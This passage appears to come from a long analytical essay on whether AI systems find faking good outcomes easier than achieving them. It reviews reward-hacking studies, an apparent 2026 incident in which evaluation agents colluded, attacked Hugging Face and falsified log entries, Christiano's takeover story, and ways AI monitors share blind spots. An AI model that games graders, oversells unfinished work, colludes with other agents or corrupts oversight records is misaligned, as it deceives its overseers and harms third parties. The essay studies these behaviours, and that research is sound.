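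Greater capability helps a faker most with making false measurements consistent. To make dozens of false readings agree, it can invent one false account of a winter, with 900 assaults instead of 1,400, and work out what every hospital, insurer and emergency line would have recorded, rather than comparing the readings pair by pair. This is almost entirely reasoning, so it should become much easier as AI improves.

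The effort needed to tamper with records depends partly on how many separate systems hold them. Suppose breaking into one organization's records takes 20 units of effort, so breaking into seven organizations' separate records takes 140. If all seven keep their records on one server that takes 50 units to break into, the faker needs only 50, and adding an eighth organization to that server doesn't increase the effort. A better hacker needs less effort in each case, but still has to break into seven systems instead of one when the records are kept separately.

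### Checks that fail together

Checks can also share a weakness when they have no server in common. This matters because organizations increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false statement. If the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false statements and the second a share p₂, then

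share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and both models miss 0.5% of false statements. If the better model's mistakes are all mistakes that the other makes too, they both miss 5%, ten times as many. In tests on 15 models whose weights are public, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written answers. Put into the example, that gives 2.1%, so a fairly modest correlation lets through about four times as many errors as independence would.

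Choosing checkers from different model families hardly helped. In one set of tests, which read the models' internal activity instead of their answers, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about as much information as two independent judges. If nine of the table's inspectors were likewise equivalent to two independent ones, they would catch the clumsy faker 19% of the time instead of 61%.

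Models' errors seem to overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. So if a city upgrades its AI auditors, each may make fewer errors, but they may also be less likely to catch each other's.

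These studies cover only honest mistakes on test questions, and nobody was trying to get a false statement past the models. A deliberate faker would presumably target the blind spots that the checkers share, so the figures look optimistic. But they apply only to AI checkers, and a measurement such as a hospital's count of stab wounds doesn't share a language model's blind spots.

### Access

Tampering gets easier with access as well as with capability. In the earlier example comparing an honest job with a fake, the honest job took an ordinary system 100 units and the fake took 425, of which 400 was for thinking and 25 for the risk of detection. Suppose that 350 of the 400 went into getting at the records and only 50 into inventing good figures. If the city then gives the system editing rights so that it can correct typing errors, the 350 units are no longer needed. A fake now takes 50 + 25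 = 75 units, which is less than the honest job, even though the system is no more capable than before.

The number of copies matters in a similar way. One copy of a system might have to break into seven organizations in turn, while a thousand copies can try all seven at once and share the methods that work. Extra copies take few resources to run, and each is only as intelligent as the first.

The city may also let the system being judged do some of the measuring. Suppose copies of that system run eight of the city's ten independent checks. If the copies cover for one another, the city still appears to have ten checks but really has two, and the chance of catching the clumsy faker falls from 65% to 19%.

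Capability and access tend to rise together, because people give more work to systems that do it well, but the two are still worth distinguishing. A city can't easily make a system less capable, but it can deny the system editing rights and keep hospital data on another server. Careless permissions alone could therefore make tampering easier for years, while it could stay hard even for a very capable system if its owners are careful.

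Adding sensors has a drawback, because each one is another thing people have to understand and maintain. *REALab* (2020), a DeepMind paper on tampering, argues that tampering is especially likely when feedback comes through a large, complicated system and people can't easily tell whether that system is working. It describes a hypothetical AI economist whose indicators improve while the real economy slumps, and the complexity of the measurements helps this happen. If people can't keep up with the added sensors, the obvious solution is to have AI manage them, which increases AI's access to the measurements.

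### A society that audits its auditors

Christiano's 2021 short story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, follows this process to its end. "Outer" means that the failure comes from the rewards. The AI systems in the story do pursue what people reward, which is making things look good on careful inspection.

In one scenario, AI systems run factories, design new ones, and invest money based on audits by other AI systems. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment, so they judge the results. At first, those results sometimes mislead them. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones corrupt the messages coming out of a city they have let the enemy take.

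People successfully fix each of these problems. If a fraud is discovered later, the AI system responsible gets a large penalty, so the systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year. People audit the auditors and put cameras in their offices. When somebody interferes with the link to one camera, a hundred others record it. In terms of the cost formulas, society keeps raising the chance of detection, so honest work remains the better choice for a long time. People get beautiful new homes, and by every measure they have, they are healthier and happier.

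Meanwhile, AI takes over measurement, with machines building and installing the sensors and carrying their data. AI watchdogs warn of hidden dangers, but people can't tell the real warnings from the bogus ones and become desensitized to both. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components that nobody can explain. Eventually the means of detecting problems fail completely, and no report shows the failure. Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors and stop or kill the people who try to intervene, while every reading looks perfect.

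In this story, greater AI capability makes the world too complicated for people to follow, but the machines can take over the sensors because they have access to them. If people had built a separate set of instruments that they understood and ran themselves, the machines would have had a much harder time. But in the story, such instruments would be far too slow and crude compared with everything else, and a country that insisted on them would fall behind its rivals.

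Christiano points out that sensors would protect people even less under other assumptions. The systems in his story aim to make everything look good, so they have to seize all the sensors at once. A system that aimed only to increase its own recorded reward would need to seize only the machines that store that record. One with an unrelated goal could ignore the sensors and prevent anyone from correcting the problem.

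One reader asked Christiano why no inspecting AI would expose the plan, given the enormous reward it could collect for doing so. Christiano says the systems compete constantly, though mostly in mundane ways, like the marketing systems of rival burger chains. He answered that an inspector earns a reward only if people can follow its evidence. If they could, developers would already have trained systems to explain such dangers to them. The final plan must therefore be one that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after somebody has pointed out every catch. It might depend on tiny machines or on interacting computer systems whose behavior people can't work out, and which would be far too expensive to test.

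He added that the story is much gloomier on this point than his own forecast. He thinks events will eventually become that hard to understand, but that people, with help from AI, will more likely have had time to solve the underlying problem by then. In the story, the world goes from somewhat strange to incomprehensible in about three years, and he thought a slower change would be much less frightening.

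The reader's challenge is stronger than Christiano's answer suggests, at least for ordinary outcomes. An inspector wouldn't have to explain the whole plan, because it could tell people to stand next to camera 41 and compare the street with the picture. That works as long as somebody can get to the street and would recognize a bad outcome there, as they would with an assault or a broken bridge. It doesn't work for a factory full of unexplained components, where inspectors with full access still don't know what they are looking at.

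### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, real AI agents put a lot of effort into tampering. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them through ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found one another through a shared store of software packages, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

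These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. The three included Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who had described the training game four years earlier, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the diamond vault.

Within hours, the agents had a cheat that gave them the right code for any task without solving it. METR believes they could have submitted that code for a perfect score. They didn't, because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

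So the agents spent days trying to make the cheat look legitimate. Hundreds of them worked on it under coordinators who handed out assignments, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The attack on Hugging Face was part of the same effort. When METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 appeared to want access to the scorer or information about it. By July 13, when METR's investigation ended, the agents had found no general way past the check they imagined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that their efforts led to "no improvement on evaluation score".

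The code alone was easy to fake. Faking both the code and a believable history of how the agent had found it was far harder, just as tampering with two sensors is harder than tampering with one. This was partly because the history already existed. Many agents had seen the right code early on and worried that the scorer would find this in their records. They would have had to make the fake consistent with what they had already done, which they couldn't find a way to change.

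METR found that about 7% of the records contained false entries, where an agent appeared to have done one thing but had done another. All the false entries METR noticed were small, obvious tests, but it warned that better fakes would have been harder to spot. In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, because METR says the false entries were in the records it was reviewing.

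It is uncertain how much harder it is to make a convincing fake than a crude one. The agents were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist, so they never learned whether an attempt had come close, and trial and error works badly without that feedback. Many of the most important agents also stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside their control shut them down. They might have succeeded with another week. Nobody ran weaker agents under the same conditions, so the incident can't show whether this difference in difficulty shrinks as capability rises.

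### Was honest work possible?

For many of these agents, faking was the only way to pass, however difficult it became. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. They included these targets unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. In the cost formulas, the term for producing the outcome was close to infinite.

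The incident is therefore poor evidence that faking has become easier than honest work, but better evidence of how agents respond to a stricter check when they can't succeed honestly. Because the agents believed that the scorer would reject a crude cheat, they attempted larger and more harmful fakes instead of returning to their tasks, much as Christiano had feared in 2018 when he wrote about making sensors harder to corrupt.

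The agents could also have honestly reported that the task seemed impossible and stopped. That would have taken almost no effort, but it wouldn't have earned a pass. OpenAI describes the problem as "difficult tasks without a safe exit" and plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping. Some agents did refuse to take part in the attack. METR searched the records and found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only a handful that considered it.

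Much of what the agents achieved depended on their access to the shared store, which let them pool their efforts. According to METR, the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. Some of the experiments needed one agent to fail while others watched. OpenAI could have prevented this collaboration by giving each agent its own store, without making any of them less capable. Its technical report now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, so that a group of agents would have to get around all of them at once.

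The investigators then ran into the problem from Christiano's story. The records were far too long for three people to read in the six days they spent at OpenAI, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

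## Do more capable models cheat more or less?

Only very capable agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether weaker ones would have cheated less. Several research groups have given the same tasks to many AI systems and counted how often each one cheats. If greater capability reduces the effort of faking relative to honest work, stronger systems should cheat more often, all else being equal. But developers train each new model differently, so capability is usually not the only difference between systems. These counts are still the closest anyone has come to testing the argument directly.

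### The evidence up to 2025

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied the capability of AI agents and little else. They trained the agents on flawed proxy rewards to control simulated traffic, respond to a pandemic, manage a patient's blood sugar and play a video game. To vary capability, they changed the size of the agents' neural networks, the length of their training, and how precisely they could observe and act. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and the shift was sometimes abrupt. In the traffic simulation, agents with smaller networks let cars merge onto the highway, while those with larger networks learned to block the on-ramps, like the cars in *Correlated Proxies*.

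These agents didn't know what people wanted, and they weren't faking anything. Language models usually do know what people want, and they cheat anyway. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, searched the running scoring code for the answer that code had already computed and returned it. o3 also disabled the step that made the scorer's timing accurate. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no each time.

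An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's large collection of software tasks. Cheating was over 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and the model eventually cheated in every run of one of these problems. METR thought the difference might be because the RE-Bench tasks are harder, or because the model could read the whole scoring program.

Instructions made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, both under the original instructions and when METR told it not to cheat. The share was 95% when METR told it to use only methods the designer probably intended, but 20 runs of each version are too few to show that this wording increased cheating. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with rewards for high scores, and knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way.

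METR's impression was that o3 cheated much more often than earlier models, but it hadn't measured this.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

A year later, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on tasks that resemble office data work, such as cleaning event logs, rebuilding damaged files and speeding up slow programs. Every task has an honest solution, and the shortcuts are the kind that careless testers often leave available.

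One task asks an agent to search a 50-megabyte log for records that meet certain conditions. In one run, o3 found the answers in a folder of the grader's notes and copied them. Another task asks the agent to train a predictive model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it never opened the model, and submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures. A program checked each run's logs for cheating. Thaman reviewed 50 of the runs it flagged, and 47 clearly involved cheating.

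The benchmark also has harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter time limits and extra checks. The table shows how many tasks each model completed and how often it cheated on each version.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
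| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

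Models that complete more tasks cheat only slightly more, which suggests that capability isn't the main cause of cheating. On the standard tasks, the correlation between task completion and cheating is about 0.26, which is weak evidence with only 13 models. Among OpenAI's models, cheating roughly rises with capability. Anthropic's cheat more up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then stop, although Claude Opus 4.5 completed slightly more tasks than o3, which cheated in nearly one run out of eight.

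Differences in training seem to matter more than capability. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but V3 then learned mostly by imitating good answers and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero completes only a few more tasks than V3 but cheats more than 20 times as often. Thaman cautions that the two models' later training differed in several ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

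The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit which systems it may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model sometimes tried to break these limits, for instance by looking up solutions online or attacking the evaluation software. More capable models did not consistently try this more or less often. AISI concluded that how developers train a model substantially affects its cheating.

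*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes the evidence on how often models cheat as mixed. It is a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI and would presumably find a rising trend useful. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The same pattern appeared on ImpossibleBench, a test whose tasks nobody can pass honestly, except that Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. On SpecBench, which uses long programming projects, more capable models cheated less. Since the exceptions differ from study to study, the test and the developer's training probably explain much of each result.

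Rogero was more confident that cheating has become more sophisticated. Early systems found simple tricks by accident, like the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key online and decoded it. It tried and failed in 16 other runs. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the commands that agents used to look up answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands.

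### Cheating at the edge of a model's ability

All 13 models in Thaman's experiment cheated more on the hard tasks, including the two Claude models that never cheated on the standard ones. The shortcuts were the same in both versions, but the runs where models succeeded honestly typically took 23 steps instead of 12. In the formulas, this raises the effort of producing a good outcome but not the effort of faking one. The argument about faking depends on models cheating more when honest work takes more effort relative to faking, and the experiment is good evidence that they do. The increase for any one of the low-cheating models could be chance, but all 13 are unlikely to have moved in the same direction by luck.

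In a related result, cheating rose sharply once a chain of tasks reached five steps. Agents could check their own work through the fourth step, but the grader marked the fifth against data they couldn't see. They may have cheated more because they could no longer tell whether honest work would pass.

This makes it hard to compare strong and weak models. A task that is hard for the weaker model may be easy for the stronger one, which then has less reason to cheat on it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) faced this problem in *EvilGenie*. They took 154 difficult programming problems and left the test answers and the scoring script in a folder that the agent could edit. On the 145 properly designed problems, three commercial coding agents rarely cheated outright. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each did it once, and Anthropic's Claude Code three times. The other nine problems had faulty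 tests that could reject a correct answer. On those nine, Codex wrote the expected answers directly into its program four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

Gabor and colleagues also compared ten models using identical tools. Cheating generally fell as models solved more of the problems, most clearly among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. There was no significant trend over time across all developers. At face value, the decline among models that solved more problems supports the objection that capability makes honest work easier and so leaves less reason to fake it. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved, and Gabor and colleagues said they couldn't rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks.

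A stronger model could cheat less on a test even if it is more likely to cheat when it gets stuck. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and models cheat only on tasks they can't do honestly. A weak model can't do 60 of them and cheats on 10% of those, so it cheats 6 times. A stronger model can't do 10 and cheats on 40% of those, so it cheats 4 times. If users then gave the stronger model harder work and it got stuck on 60 tasks out of 100, it would cheat 24 times.

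Impossible tasks avoid this problem, because no model can do them honestly. ImpossibleBench uses such tasks, and its results, as Rogero describes them, suggest that stronger models cheat more when stuck, except for Claude. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier Claude models. In an extreme case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, setting off a security alert.

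The strongest evidence that cheating need not rise with capability comes from a more recent test by Anthropic, which Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from everything else. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its more capable successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

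A model might leave its sandbox less often because honest work is easier for it, but a twelvefold drop between two versions of the same model looks more like a result of better training. Mythos 5.2's outputs also mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which makes its good behavior harder to interpret. Anyone who thinks cheating inevitably rises with capability still has to explain the drop. Thaman's results for the Claude 4.5 models are also harder to explain away, since those models had the same shortcuts available as the other models and rarely took them, even on the hard tasks.

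### What a cheating rate leaves out

All of these rates count only detected cheating. METR searched one set of runs for cheating by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model read the transcripts. Both methods found two of the five known cases, only the transcript review found another two, and only the score check found the fifth.

Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of animals counted twice. Here that gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so the two methods would have missed only one case. But the formula assumes the methods miss cases independently. Both would probably miss a subtle cheat with an ordinary score and an innocent-looking transcript, and METR warned that the real number could be much higher.

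Undetected cheating matters most when comparing models of different strength. Suppose a weaker model cheats in 10% of runs and investigators catch 90% of those cases, so they measure a rate of 9%. A stronger model cheats in 20% of runs but hides it better, so investigators catch only 40% of cases and measure 8%. The measured rate would fall even though the stronger model cheats twice as often. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but AISI and Thaman both describe their rates as lower limits.

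The figure also depends on what counts as cheating. On the properly designed problems in EvilGenie, Claude Code wrote answers directly into the program 2.1% of the time. On another 20.7% of problems, it submitted a rough method that could pass many of the tests without solving the problem in general. An evaluator might call that an honest best effort or an attempt to look finished. If rough methods count as cheating, Claude Code's rate is nearly 23%, compared with 1.4% for Codex and 0.7% for Gemini CLI. Without them, Claude Code cheated on only two more problems than either of the other agents.

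Even a perfectly measured cheating rate doesn't show how much effort cheating takes compared with honest work. A model may cheat often because cheating is easy, because honest work is hard, or because training has left it inclined to cheat. Thaman's log-searching task shows how a researcher could compare the effort directly. The honest solution takes roughly eight steps, and o3 copied the grader's answers in two, so cheating took about a quarter of the effort for one model on one task. Measuring the same ratio for a dozen models of increasing strength, on tasks matched to their ability, would be much more informative than measuring how often they cheat.

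The growing sophistication of cheating also has two possible explanations. Elaborate cheats may have become easy enough for models to attempt, as the argument predicts, or evaluators may have blocked the simple cheats, leaving only elaborate ones. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because blocking can reduce cheating. When Thaman hid the grader's files, protected the scoring scripts and checked each step, cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and models completed almost as many tasks as before. Thaman expects each round of such fixes to achieve less as models get better at finding subtler exploits.

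### Work that is hard to check

Programming tests have scoring scripts, so somebody can usually find out whether a model cheated. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is more worried about work that has no such scripts. In April 2026 he described months of giving long and difficult projects to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often left out the trickiest parts, reported that they had finished, and supplied a long list of what they had done. He wrote that AI models seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. His observation is very close to the claim that faking good outcomes gets easier relative to producing them as AI becomes more capable.

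In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that he could interrupt it while it ran. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, added no way to interrupt it and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described the leftover old code as a deliberate choice to keep the program compatible with earlier versions. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it hadn't.

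As in that case, the models usually admitted a problem when he asked about it directly, but they rarely volunteered one. He never saw them tell a clear, obviously intentional lie. On some very hard tasks without a clean scoring program, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

This is one researcher's experience, and Greenblatt points out that his use of AI is unusual. He gives models work at the limit of their ability and leaves them alone for long periods, so he sees more failures than most people would. He also moved to harder projects around when Opus 4.6 came out, so he couldn't fairly compare it with its predecessor. Other people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less. He gave a 70% chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on similar work of similar difficulty for the models of the time. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where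 experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

Some people who recognize this behavior think it is only habit. They argue that a model pursuing good verdicts would change its approach when its user objected. In practice, a user can explain that overselling wastes time, and the model agrees but then oversells again, which pleases nobody. On this view, training rewarded moves such as stopping early and writing a confident summary, and the model now repeats them even where they aren't rewarded. Greenblatt similarly suspects a jumble of motives and half-conscious rules of thumb that did well in training, with no deliberate plan behind them.

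A model that cheats out of habit produces the same few fakes, so users can learn to spot them and developers can train against them. A model that works out what each new judge will reward can invent a new fake for each check, and should get better at this as it gets more capable. But even habitual cheating can take a lot of work to manage. Greenblatt needed checklists, separate AI reviewers and a rule that the model couldn't stop until it had declared the work complete, and it still sometimes declared this when the work wasn't complete.

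In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that two models overstated their results in their write-ups of a real research problem. It had asked them to invent a method for training AI as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

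Epoch could tell how little the models had achieved only because the human method already existed. Most research has nothing to compare a disappointing result with. Overstating the results also took the models hardly any extra effort, since they had to write a report anyway, but they couldn't make a real advance with the money Epoch was willing to spend. However, the models may have overstated their results by mistake, and a test of two models can't show whether the gap between claims and results grows with capability.

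### Does training strengthen the inclination to cheat?

Developers can make a model more capable by training it further or by letting it think for longer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested how both affect cheating in eight settings, five of which had nothing to do with programming. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link when the customer was angry. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

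One comparison covered four pairs of models, each consisting of an earlier version and one with further reinforcement learning on reasoning. The further training raised cheating in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings, which resemble much of the training, and 43% in the others. Part of the increase came from greater ability, because some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat.

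Varying how long a model thinks is a cleaner test of capability, since it leaves the model's training unchanged. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low. The effect was small, though, and for three of the models the margins of error overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting where more thinking led to less cheating. These results modestly support the idea that capability itself encourages cheating, and they suggest that the type of training matters more.

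A model that cheats more after training may have learned particular tricks, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. These are hard to tell apart because a grader normally rewards what developers want, so both kinds of model usually behave well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated them by giving models false beliefs.

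The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such behavior to imitate. If a model follows the grader's preferences over those of OpenAI's leaders, its two copies should behave in opposite ways.

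In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its programming task without it. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

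Højmark and colleagues' main measure compares such pairs by their log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ is the rate when the grader favors the behavior and p₂ is the rate when the grader opposes it. Applied to the broken promises, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. In other words, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise, and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70.

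The late version was also the more honest of the two when it thought the grader would reward honesty. So the training had made o3's honesty depend on what it thought the grader would reward, rather than making o3 more dishonest in general. This is safe only while the grader rewards the right thing and can tell when it has happened.

The researchers also tested harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, to see whether this went beyond honesty. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. Results changed much less between earlier and later versions when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to any authority it read about. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other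 two. The researchers considered several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and judged that none accounted for the trend.

They found a similar effect in models trained to cheat on tests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its programming style toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat shifted by 86 points. The same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

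It is unclear how far these findings extend to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo also had the smallest increase in cheating of Nishimura-Gasparian's four pairs. Its reinforcement learning was probably much lighter than o3's, which could explain both results, but o3's training could also have been unusual.

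*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, training on a wider variety of tasks favors strategies that work across tasks, such as pleasing the grader.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts at tasks. If there are 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds, it gets about 10. Working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts either way, so variety gives it an advantage over narrower tricks. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model, where enough variety makes reasoning about reward eventually dominate, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer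 it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

The same arithmetic applies to an honest strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out what the user wants and doing it. However varied the tasks are, training favors pleasing the grader over this strategy only where the grader makes mistakes, because the two strategies earn the same reward everywhere else. If this is right, the habits that Greenblatt's critics describe should be most common in models trained on a narrow range of tasks. As developers broaden the training, those habits would give way to either the honest strategy or pleasing the grader, depending on how often the graders are wrong.

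## Does greater capability make people and AI graders easier to persuade?

A grader's error rate depends partly on the work it judges. If better models write more convincing accounts of failed work, graders will make more mistakes even if they are just as careful, and training will more often reward models for pleasing graders.

The AI system in charge of cutting crime could argue that cities should spend more on street lights, win the council's approval for a patrol plan that won't work, or convince the council that assaults fell last winter when they rose. The argument about faking depends on the last two getting easier as AI becomes more capable, but most experiments measure changes of opinion, as in the first example, and an AI can change opinions honestly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates giving people reasons that they can inspect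 and reject from manipulating them by deception.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person to agree with a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

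The researchers gave a set of open models the same basic chat training to isolate the effect of size. Among these models, each tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model increased its effect on opinion by about 1.8 points. Across all the models, the increase was 1.6 points. Size made no clear difference among models that companies had trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how much they moved opinion. On the overall trend, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain that much from size alone.

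The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 points for commercial ones. The method raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

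Size is an imperfect measure of capability, because later training also makes models more capable. But a small model caught up with GPT-4o when a reward model picked its replies, which suggests that general ability is not the main cause. The reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on about 56,000 persuasive conversations, so the small model's result depended partly on a larger model's ability. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but there were large differences between developers, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

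### More claims, true or false

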